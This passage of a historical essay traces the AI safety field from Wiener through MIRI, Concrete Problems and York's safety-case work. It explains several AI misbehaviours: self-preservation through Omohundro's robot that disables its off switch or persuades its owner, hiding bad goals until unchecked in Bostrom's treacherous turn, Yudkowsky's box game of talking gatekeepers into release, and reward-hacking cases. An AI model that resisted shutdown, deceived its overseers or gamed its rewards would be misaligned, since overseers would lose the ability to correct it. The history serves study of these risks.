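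Many people shared Samuel's view of computers. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program. Wiener thought such reassurance was part of the problem. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness, because people let the word "machine" keep them from thinking about what particular machines could and could not do.

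Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, discusses Wiener's article alongside the public's more immediate fears about unemployment and nuclear war. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 a decade later. In Pomona, California, missile tests opened automatic garage doors, and residents wondered whether opening their garages might launch a missile. The Navy, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early work on AI, and they presumably had little interest in studying how to control machines that did not exist.

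Newspaper coverage probably didn't help the subject's reputation among scientists. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping about Wiener headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". AI then progressed much more slowly than Good had expected, and the question came to seem less urgent.

AI safety in the narrow sense therefore dates from about 1960 by the first of the five marks, which is that recognised researchers have stated the problem in print. But few people built on what Wiener wrote. Decades later, a member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss risks from AI, posted *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* to point out how closely it matched the forum's own discussions.

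### The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute

In the 1990s, people who took ideas like Vinge's seriously met on internet mailing lists. They included Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosophy student, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager. In 2000 Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins.

The institute first aimed to build superhuman AI quickly, because Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. He soon gave up that assumption. In 2001 he published a long account of what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that has goals beneficial to people and keeps them while it rewrites its own program. He argued that a machine with good goals would have a reason to keep them. He later compared such a machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to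 kill people, because he didn't want people to die. The same reasoning implies that a machine with bad goals would keep those too.

The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. That year Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a mathematical difficulty with keeping goals. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict every action its successor will take, so it needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But the two programs use the same system of proof, and a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 says that

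if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X.

T is a system of proof and X is any statement. If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T could therefore prove every statement, including false ones like "1 = 2". The program can prove that a successor's proofs are reliable if the successor uses a weaker system of proof, but then each generation's system is weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions, and other researchers worked on the problem afterwards. The result is real, but it may not matter much in practice, since few AI systems decide what to do by proving theorems.

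Bostrom took a more conventional route, founding the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. It studied AI along with other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases. A few people could now earn a living by thinking about superhuman AI, either at MIRI, which was funded by donations, or in academic posts at Oxford. By the third mark, the narrow field began on a tiny scale sometime between 2000 and 2005.

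### Goals that follow from other goals

In 2008 Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can. He argued that, unless their designers took precautions, systems with very different goals would tend to acquire the same subgoals: improving themselves, protecting their goals from changes, avoiding being switched off, and obtaining more resources. He thought some of these subgoals would be dangerous whatever the programmer had intended, whereas Samuel had assumed that subsidiary intentions would be harmless because they came from the programmer.

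One of his examples was a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. Suppose it wins 60% of its games and its owner plans to switch it off after 100 games. It could disable the switch in the time it takes to play ten games, and then have time for 990 more.

| Plan | Games played | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 100 | 60 |
| Disable the switch | 990 | 594 |

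The robot would score far higher by disabling the switch, so it could do this without fearing death or disliking its owner. The owner could take away 1,000 points for touching the switch, but the robot might then do better by persuading the owner not to press it. The owner has to think of each of these possibilities, just as the users of Weld and Etzioni's softbot had to think of each thing it must not disturb.

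The example requires a robot that knows about the switch, plans far ahead, and counts toward its goal the games it would play after the owner wanted it to stop. A program that only looks for the best move in the current game would not take the switch into account. Much of the disagreement about Omohundro's argument is therefore about whether developers will build systems that pursue goals over long periods. They have commercial reasons to, because an assistant that can manage a project for a month is worth more than one that only answers questions.

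Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put these ideas into a longer argument. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine could be brilliant and still have making paperclips as its only goal. If it improved quickly enough, it might become more powerful than everyone else combined before anybody could respond. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and stops once they can't.

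Richard Loosemore disputed this picture in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, one of the critical papers listed in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He argued that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would also notice that it had misunderstood its instructions. If it planned to make people happy by forcing drugs on them, it would see that nobody had meant that. The usual reply is that the machine might understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they had programmed. This reply seems right for a machine whose goal is a fixed formula, but it is weaker for one that learns its goals from what people say and do, because understanding its makers better might also improve its goals.

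Bostrom's book became a bestseller. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers in the first stage of its review cited him. The review covered only research on aligning AI with human values, so the figure is weak evidence about his influence on AI research as a whole.

### Who coined "AI safety"

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says he coined the term "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", or "AI Safety" for short, in 2010 and presented his ideas at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.) Before 2010, the usual names for the field were "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI".

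Yampolskiy claims only that, as far as he knows, he was the first to use the phrase in a peer-reviewed publication and make it popular. He allows that somebody may have used it informally before him. A footnote adds that Rodd had used "Safe AI" in the title of a paper in 1995. Rodd's phrase described much the same concern with making AI systems safe, so work on the subject may predate Yampolskiy's name for it.

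As evidence that the name caught on, he lists 11 web pages that use it. None of the pages with a date in the address is from before August 2014, so most people probably adopted the name several years after he proposed it.

In the same paper, Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 people in the world were working on the problem full time, out of about 10,000 working on AI. He doesn't explain how he counted the 100, but he was apparently counting people who worried about controlling very intelligent machines, so someone building a safety case for a neural network at York might have been left out. He adds that only about a dozen of the 100 had formal training in relevant fields, which he says include mathematics, psychology and ethics. That figure is hard to believe if he meant training in any one of them.

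He adds that people regarded the field as science fiction or pseudoscience in its early days, but that it was becoming mainstream. Two years earlier, John Fox had told MIRI something similar about AI researchers' attitudes. The early reputation fits the people who worried about superintelligence much better than it fits Rushby or Fox, whose work had support from NASA and a cancer charity.

Yampolskiy's list of AI failures in the paper shows how hard it was to separate AI safety from safety engineering. He leaves out accidents with ordinary software and industrial robots because intelligence didn't cause them, but he includes a false nuclear alarm from a Soviet warning system in 1983 and a robot that killed a man in a car factory in 2015. Safety engineers would consider both incidents part of their own field.

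### The first conversations with safety engineers

Yampolskiy used the word "engineering" before he drew much on engineers' work. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox (2012) called for "a new science of safety engineering" for intelligent agents. They argued against giving machines rights and against relying on limits to a machine's behaviour. They wanted developers to build systems with values friendly to humans, and to prove that the systems would keep those values even while improving themselves.

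Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's reference list includes Butler, Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, but not Leveson, Rushby, Rodd, or John Fox's book with Das. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox may have known about safety engineering, but they did not build on its main works.

The list also has two exceptions, Weld and Etzioni's paper on softbots and the work of Diana Gordon-Spears, a computer scientist who studied what happens when an agent keeps learning after somebody has verified it. Checking the whole agent again after every change would take too long, so she worked out which changes could not break which properties. For example, if an engineer has proved that an agent can never reach a dangerous state, and learning only removes some of the agent's possible moves, the proof still holds because there is no new route to that state. If learning adds a move, the engineer has to check again, but sometimes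 only part of the agent. This is a small, practical version of the problem that Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox wanted to solve for superhuman machines, and she had been publishing on it since the late 1990s.

In 2013 and 2014 MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed a series of engineers and researchers and published the conversations online. They included Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof, and Kathleen Fisher, who had run a Pentagon programme to build drones and vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. He also interviewed André Platzer, who proved safety properties of computer-controlled trains and cars, and Diana Spears (formerly Gordon-Spears). Muehlhauser usually asked about their own research first, and often then asked whether the same methods could work for much more capable AI.

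Michael Fisher, of the University of Liverpool, had perhaps the most useful idea for that purpose. He and his colleagues had pointed out in 2013 that nobody can prove that a robot will never cause an accident, because the world is too unpredictable. They proposed proving properties of its decisions instead, for example that it never chooses an action it believes to be dangerous. This works when a program makes its decisions with readable rules and goals. It would be much harder for a neural network, because an engineer may not be able to tell what the system believes.

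In an interview, Muehlhauser asked John Fox whether people were likely to work out how to make an AGI safe. Fox replied that safety had rarely come easily, and that quite a few boilers had exploded before steam engines got the governors that made them safer. He suspected that a guarantee might be impossible even in principle, and said that nobody had yet defined "safe" in computational terms. For software that must not fail, he recommended formal specification and model checking. He also thought that medical AI researchers had much to learn from people who studied superhuman machines, and could offer them experience of using autonomous programs in real hospitals.

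These interviews are good evidence that by 2014 at least one institute in the narrow field knew about the older research and wanted to learn from it. They are weaker evidence of influence, because an interview takes much less effort than a joint project.

### When the first failure may be the last

Engineers often improve a product by running it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. People who worried about superintelligence argued that this method would not work for it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker contrast AI safety with cybersecurity, where experts try to reduce the number of successful attacks. With a superintelligent system, they argue, a single failure could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery, so the goal has to be no successful attacks at all. They thought developers could still test separate modules, but should not release an almost finished superintelligence to users to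 find the bugs, or run it to see how it performs.

Wiener had made part of this argument when he wrote that nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars. With Omohundro's and Bostrom's additions, the whole argument goes like this:

1. Testing and fixing works only if people survive each failure and can still change the system afterwards.
2. A system that pursues the wrong goal has a reason to prevent such changes, and a superintelligent one may be able to.
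3. Tests on a weak or confined version may not reveal the wrong goal, because the system does better by behaving well until it no longer has to.
4. The first failure that reveals the problem may therefore also be the last.

As with a reactor's shutdown system, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to support the claim that a superintelligent system fails no more than once in 10,000 runs. A system that failed slightly more often than that would have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe during the test.

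The economist Robin Hanson disputed the second step in a long online debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He expected AI to improve gradually, through many small advances spread across many companies, so that no single system would get far enough ahead to defeat everybody else. He also expected people to see many smaller failures first and learn from them. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to improve itself could overtake the rest in days or weeks. Their disagreement is largely about how fast design gets harder, which is also the main question about Good's explosion. But gradual progress would not remove the third step. If a system has a reason to hide its goal while it is weak, people may learn from its small failures what it does badly without learning what it intends.

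Developers could also keep the system on an isolated computer and test it there. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show that this would not be safe. He played a confined AI in a text conversation, and the other player only had to go two hours without letting him out. He persuaded the first two players to release him, and one of three more who played for larger sums of money. He never published the conversations, so nobody can judge how he did it. Five volunteers in a game are not much like trained staff guarding a dangerous machine, but the experiment does show that a person's determination to refuse is a weak safeguard.

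Yampolskiy goes further than the argument requires when he claims, as a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system will eventually fail, and that anyone whose system has not failed should just wait longer. This isn't a theorem, and no observation could refute it. A risk that is present every year also doesn't have to add up to certain disaster. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% in the first year and people learn enough to halve it every year after that, the total risk stays below 2% however long they wait. If the chance stays at 1% a year, the probability of getting through a century is only about 37%. The important question is whether people can keep reducing the risk without a catastrophe to learn from.

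Safety engineers have some experience with this, because their methods for missiles and nuclear reactors did not depend on waiting for accidents. The argument is therefore an objection to testing and fixing, but not to safety engineering as a whole.

It does show where the older methods would need to change. A missile's designers understood its physics fairly well, and the hazards they listed stayed the same while they worked on them. The turntable in a radiation machine had no means of searching for a way around its interlock. Security engineers do plan for opponents who search for ways around safeguards, which is a good reason to borrow from them, as Yampolskiy suggested, although those opponents have so far been people.

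## Two research communities take up machine learning, 2015 to 2021

In 2015, people worried about superhuman AI began to win support from researchers building AI. In early January, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had started the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico where leading AI researchers met people from MIRI and Oxford. The institute also circulated an open letter.

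The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists prominent signatories, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had helped to revive neural networks, also signed. So did Weld and Etzioni, who had written about softbots in 1994, and Christopher Bishop, whose work on a neural network for oil pipelines dates from the same year. Leveson, Rushby and John Fox are not on the list.

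The letter committed its signatories to little beyond the view that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and it does not contain the word "safety". Tegmark reportedly wanted to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought the press exaggerated the danger. More than 8,000 people had signed by early 2016, but their signatures are weak evidence that they were worried about extinction.

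A longer research agenda with the same title went with the letter, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later put it online. They grouped the computer science under four questions:

- Verification: did the developers build the system right, so that it meets its specification?
- Validity: did they build the right system, so that meeting the specification doesn't cause harm?
- Security: can they stop outsiders from manipulating it?
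- Control: if they built it wrong, can people still correct it once it is running?

Software engineers had distinguished verification from validation in nearly the same words since about 1980. Russell and colleagues write that a proof about an AI system has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ,

where φ is a list of assumptions and ψ is a specification. Suppose somebody proves that a robot vacuum cleaner on a flat floor (φ) will pick up as much dirt as possible (ψ). The robot can still fail by meeting a staircase, which makes φ false. It can also keep emptying its own bin, as in the earlier example, because ψ should have been about a clean floor. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right specification, since there is no formal definition of what people want to compare it with.

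Much of this came from formal methods. Russell and colleagues cite seL4 as a sign of progress and quote Weld and Etzioni on why people will want good evidence that agents are safe. They also point out that a robot's designers know only part of its surroundings, a difficulty the seL4 team did not have.

They argued that even a small chance of superhuman AI could justify a modest amount of long-term research, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. They added that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

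### Grants and research posts

Elon Musk promised $10 million for research after he saw who had signed the letter. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). It planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,186,000 of this.

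The projects varied a lot. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, while Michael Webb at Stanford studied how to keep AI's effects on the economy beneficial. Thomas Dietterich, president of the main association of AI researchers, wanted learning systems to notice when they were failing to cope with situations their designers had not anticipated, which he called "unknown unknowns".

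Kumar described the subject as a new branch of AI research. A grant competition of this size was new, but anyone who knew Rushby's or Fox's work was already familiar with the problems.

Permanent posts followed. In 2016 Stuart Russell, one of the agenda's authors, opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million in funding over five years, recommended by Open Philanthropy. By 2017 there were also safety teams at DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and at OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015. Paid work is the third mark of a serious field, and in the narrow field it had grown from a few donor-funded posts to teams at a leading university and two leading companies.

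The Berkeley researchers soon partly answered the problem of Omohundro's chess robot, which disables its off switch. Suppose a household robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants an old sofa thrown away. Throwing it away scores 10 points if the owner wants it gone and −10 if not, so the expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, the owner can prevent the mistake, which then scores 0 instead of −10, and the expected score rises to 0.6 × 10, or 6. A robot that is unsure what people want can therefore have a reason to leave its off switch alone, but only if it remains unsure and the owner judges correctly and in time.

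### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of problems that machine learning researchers could start work on immediately. They wanted to discuss accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a designer did not intend, without relying on superintelligence, which they thought could lead to needlessly speculative arguments. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

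| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Nearest older engineering idea |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is quicker | Weld and Etzioni's constraints on what an agent may disturb |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Mistakes in specifications, as at Kletz's chemical reactor |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone, because nobody has time to check every item | Sampling inspection in factories, where staff examine a few items thoroughly |
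| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Backup controllers, as for the simulated gas turbine |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Bishop's test for unfamiliar inputs, and the stated context of a safety case |

The older ideas in the table are the closest matches, but Amodei and colleagues did not derive their problems from all of them. They did cite Weld and Etzioni. The two papers differ mainly in who has to think of the vase. Weld and Etzioni's user had to list what the softbot must not disturb, while Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty for disturbing things:

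score = reward for the task − λ × change to the surroundings,

where λ sets how much the change matters. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for carrying a box straight through the vase and 9 for the slower route around it. If λ is 1 and a broken vase counts as 5 units of change, the direct route scores only 5, so the robot goes around.

Measuring change is the hard part. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it gains by stopping people from moving their own chairs. It could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still can do harm if the robot is holding a heavy box. Another proposal was to limit the robot's influence, for example by keeping a bucket of water out of a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence counts the outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million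 homes scores no higher than an ordinary light switch.

Reward hacking is closely related to the specification mistakes that Leveson had studied. Unlike a program with fixed rules, which follows a bad specification only in the ways its programmers wrote, a learning program tries many actions and keeps those that score well. In one early experiment that Amodei and colleagues cite, an evolving circuit that was supposed to keep time became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles, often on fire, hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race, and scored about 20% more than human players.

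Several of the proposed defences would have been familiar to safety engineers. Amodei and colleagues suggested proving parts of the system correct, isolating the agent from the device that calculates its reward, and using several different rewards. They warned that one kind of bad behaviour might still score well on all of them, much as Knight and Leveson's students had made the same mistakes. They also suggested trip wires, weaknesses that developers deliberately leave in place and monitor. If an agent exploits one, developers learn that it is looking for loopholes, although a very capable agent might recognise the trap.

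Scalable oversight concerns work that takes too long to check thoroughly every time. An owner might need hours to judge how well a robot has cleaned an office, but a learning program needs thousands of such judgments. Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the program its true score in only some cases, perhaps 10%, and letting it learn which easier-to-check signs predict that score.

OpenAI and DeepMind tried something similar in 2017. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots. This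 is unusually strong evidence for the second mark, work that others build on.

Researchers had already done more on safe exploration than on any of the other problems. A robot helicopter, for instance, can follow a fixed rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when designers know everything that could go wrong, but a program running a power grid could fail in far more ways than anyone could list. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting a program experiment only where a trusted controller could still rescue it, so a helicopter may dive as long as it has room to pull out. As with the gas turbine, this requires a good model of the machine before learning begins.

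Distributional shift means that a system meets different inputs in use from those in its training. One way to allow for this is to give each training example x the weight

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x),

where p₀(x) is how common such examples were in training and p*(x) is how common they are in use. Suppose 90% of a speech recogniser's training recordings are quiet and 10% noisy, and it gets 2% of words wrong in the quiet ones and 20% in the noisy ones. Its average error in training is 3.8%. If half of its users are in noisy places, each noisy recording should count five times and each quiet one 0.56 times, which gives a more realistic error of 11%.

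The calculation needs some noisy recordings to weight. It also assumes that the relationship between sounds and words has not changed, and Amodei and colleagues warn that nobody can test this from the unlabelled recordings alone. In their experience, speech recognisers also tended to remain confident when they were wrong. They wanted systems that could at least detect an unfamiliar input and then ask a person or act cautiously.

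Amodei and colleagues knew some of the older research. They praised work verifying an aircraft collision avoidance system, but observed that people who studied the safety of physical systems had paid little attention to modern machine learning, where formal verification was often not feasible. Reluplex, a program for checking small neural networks, came out the next year. Their survey of related communities also covers MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, but doesn't mention system safety engineers or safety cases.

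### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

Most of the examples in *Concrete Problems* were imaginary. For a workshop in 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, at New York University, compared three of the five problems with what had happened to real products. They argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) that accidents usually involve the people and organisations around a system as well as its design.

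On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as other things, including a bicycle. It discarded her earlier path each time it reclassified her, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

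The operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at her phone. Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did. The Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and treated Uber's safety culture as the source of several contributing factors, though Raji and Dobbe call the inadequate safety culture the official cause.

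The second crash was similar. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck because the system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have braked at any time, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that he relied too much on the automation, and that monitoring his hands on the steering wheel was a poor way to keep him attentive. MacKenzie had attributed most computer-related deaths before 1993 to similar problems in how people and machines interacted.

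For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose an IBM system meant to advise on cancer treatment. A Houston cancer centre had spent $62 million on it over five years. The system relied on official guidelines and journal articles because it could not use patients' records, and its advice was often too general to help. They also write that it would not have changed its advice in response to a 2018 drug trial that included only four lung cancer patients. This illustrates the weakness reasonably well, but the centre had already dropped the system by then.

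Some of the cases fit the research problems only loosely. Safe exploration concerns a program that tries out actions to learn, while Uber was collecting data from a car under test. The crash is therefore more relevant to how companies test cars than to safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues had also written that their methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each product.

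Raji and Dobbe are more persuasive about where a researcher should start. Someone starting with *Concrete Problems* would ask what was wrong with Uber's objective, data or learning process. But even perfect solutions to the paper's five problems would not have made the operator's managers check the recordings. One of Leveson's control diagrams would have included the operator and her managers from the beginning.

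### Was the name a bid for respectability?

David Krueger, who was starting a PhD in machine learning at about this time and later became a research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks people worried about extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable, by including matters such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. This would explain the broad scope of *Concrete Problems*.

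They certainly had reason to want respectability. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalls watching the White House's meetings on AI that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. That June, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and that it was essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) also emphasised that the problems were practical.

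The term "AI safety" was also being applied to a wider range of work. In August 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) described all 37 grant winners as AI safety research teams, including those working on economics and on explaining a robot's decisions. In March 2018, *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Avin, 2018) put *Concrete Problems*, as near-term, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as long-term, under one heading, "Accident Risk (AI Safety)".

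But the dates don't quite fit Krueger's account. Yampolskiy had been promoting the name since 2010. On 11 January 2015, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, said "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed the letter, and gave Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as examples of the latter. So at least some people in the narrow field were already using the name for themselves before the grants and *Concrete Problems* broadened it. Amodei and colleagues also wrote that the public often called their subject "AI safety", so they were probably following common usage.

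Amodei and colleagues gave a scientific reason for broadening the subject when they argued that experiments on current systems should be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who worked on safety at DeepMind, led a session on this approach in 2018. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* says the approach focuses on problems that researchers expect in advanced AI and can already investigate in current systems. People who believed such experiments were useful would have studied current systems whether or not it improved their reputation, so broadening the subject doesn't prove that they were after respectability.

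Krueger was close to the events, and his impression that the broader meaning helped the narrow field win acceptance is probably right. But none of the documents from the time shows anyone choosing the name for that purpose. Safety engineers might also object to the idea that cars were an addition, since they had been worrying about AI in vehicles for decades.

### York and the safety case for a neural network

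The University of York, where Kurd and Kelly had worked on safety cases for neural networks, started the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in January 2018. It had £12 million from the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that owns Lloyd's Register, which began by inspecting ships. That was more than twice what the Future of Life Institute had awarded in 2015, but the programme attracted far less publicity.

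On 18 September 2018 researchers held the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, alongside a long-running European conference on computer safety. John Bragg, who worked for the missile maker MBDA, and Ibrahim Habli of York presented a safety case for a system that goes on learning by reinforcement while in use. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that such a system is acceptably safe if four claims hold:

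1. Its present configuration is safe.
2. When it learns something and changes its behaviour, the change introduces no new hazard.
3. If it can't change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
4. The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The second claim is very hard to support, because engineers must show that it holds for changes that have not happened yet. Bragg and Habli left the evidence for a later paper. They warned that strict limits on learning could sometimes make a system less safe by preventing it from finding safer behavior.

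They had read some of the other community's work. They cite Bostrom and Yampolskiy, and they discuss Russell's proposal that robots should learn human values from people's choices, asking whose values a robot should learn when people disagree. A later survey, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, drew on safety engineering and machine learning and cited Bostrom and *Concrete Problems*, so by then a few researchers were reading both literatures.

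York's most detailed contribution was AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021. It is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. For a network that detects pedestrians, the six stages might go like this:

1. Engineers take a safety requirement from the hazard analysis of the whole car, such as detecting anyone on a crossing 50 metres ahead.
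2. They turn it into requirements that they can test, including how often the network may miss someone and which weather it must handle.
3. They specify the data. It should include people in wheelchairs, for example, and have accurate labels.
4. Developers train the network and explain their choice of design.
5. Other people test it on images that the developers have not seen.
6. Engineers install it in the car and monitor whether their assumptions hold on the road.

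Each stage produces evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough. The second stage is easy to get wrong. Suppose the network examines ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in one in five. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone for a full second would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. But a network that misses a person in a grey coat against a grey wall will probably miss the same person in the next image, so the engineers need a separate limit on consecutive misses.

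AMLAS sets out what engineers should argue but leaves them to judge how much evidence is enough. It applies mainly to networks that finish training before use, so it does not solve Bragg and Habli's problem of future changes. It also relies on the hazard analysis in the first stage. If nobody at Uber had considered people crossing the road outside a marked crossing, a well-documented network could have met all its requirements and still failed to recognise Herzberg.

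### Standards for cars and aircraft

Car makers could not rely on test driving alone to prove their self-driving cars safe. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. The figure comes from the same formula Littlewood and Strigini used, 3 divided by the failure rate, which for American drivers is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any major change to the software could mean starting again.

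The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, first appeared in 2011 and deals with faults. But a network can miss a white truck even when no part of the car is broken. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers using it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. The unknown hazardous situations are much the same as Dietterich's "unknown unknowns".

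In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional standard specifically on AI in road vehicles, which it must review within three years. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, has required a safety case since 2020.

Aviation has moved more slowly. Developers following its established software guidelines are expected to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for an individual weight in a neural network. American and European standards bodies began joint work on a replacement process for machine learning in 2019. The European Union's aviation regulator issued its first guidance in 2021, excluding systems that continue to learn in service, and made formal proposals in November 2025. Aviation's main rules for learned components were still in draft at the start of 2026.

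### What each community knew of the other

In November 2018 a research engineer at MIT told the safety engineers' mailing list about Krakovna's website, which collected examples of AI systems that followed their instructions in undesirable ways. In *AI and safety*, Peter Ladkin replied that the term "AI safety" might have nothing to do with "safety as we conceive it". He quoted a list of research topics that ranged from corrupted training data to superintelligence, and objected that nothing in it connected the topics to harm. He wondered whether these researchers meant reliability, and said engineers had been pointing out the confusion between safety and reliability for three decades.

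Ladkin had a point that the list named technical problems without saying who might get hurt, but reliability is the wrong word for reward hacking. Another member, Dariusz Walter, noticed that none of the systems in Krakovna's collection had broken its explicit rules, so they seemed reliable. The danger was in the rules, as it had been at Kletz's reactor. Later in *AI and safety*, Matthew Squair recalled Leveson's advice to judge safety by what people want instead of by the specification, and Rob Alexander noted that DeepMind's safety team had its own terms for the gap between the two.

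Members of the list took three days to connect reward hacking with ideas they already knew. Squair and Alexander both recognised the problem as an old one, and Alexander pointed out that it was not limited to software. The discussion suggests that, at least on this problem, vocabulary and reading habits separated the two communities more than any deep disagreement did.

In August 2020, Francis Rhys Ward tried to introduce the communities to each other in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities*. Ward had worked on York's programme before starting a doctorate at Imperial College London. He described safety engineers, who set requirements for present systems and gather evidence that the systems meet them, and a newer "AI safety/longtermist" community concerned with machines smarter than people. He thought safety engineers could learn about the problems of very capable AI,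 and the newer community could use the engineers' methods. Aryeh Englander, at Johns Hopkins University, had also recently called for more collaboration.

The two communities could use the same word to mean different things. DeepMind's researchers divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, terms that a safety engineer might also have chosen. Ward explains that by "assurance" they meant monitoring and controlling a system in operation, while York's engineers meant producing evidence, both before and during use, that the system was safe enough.

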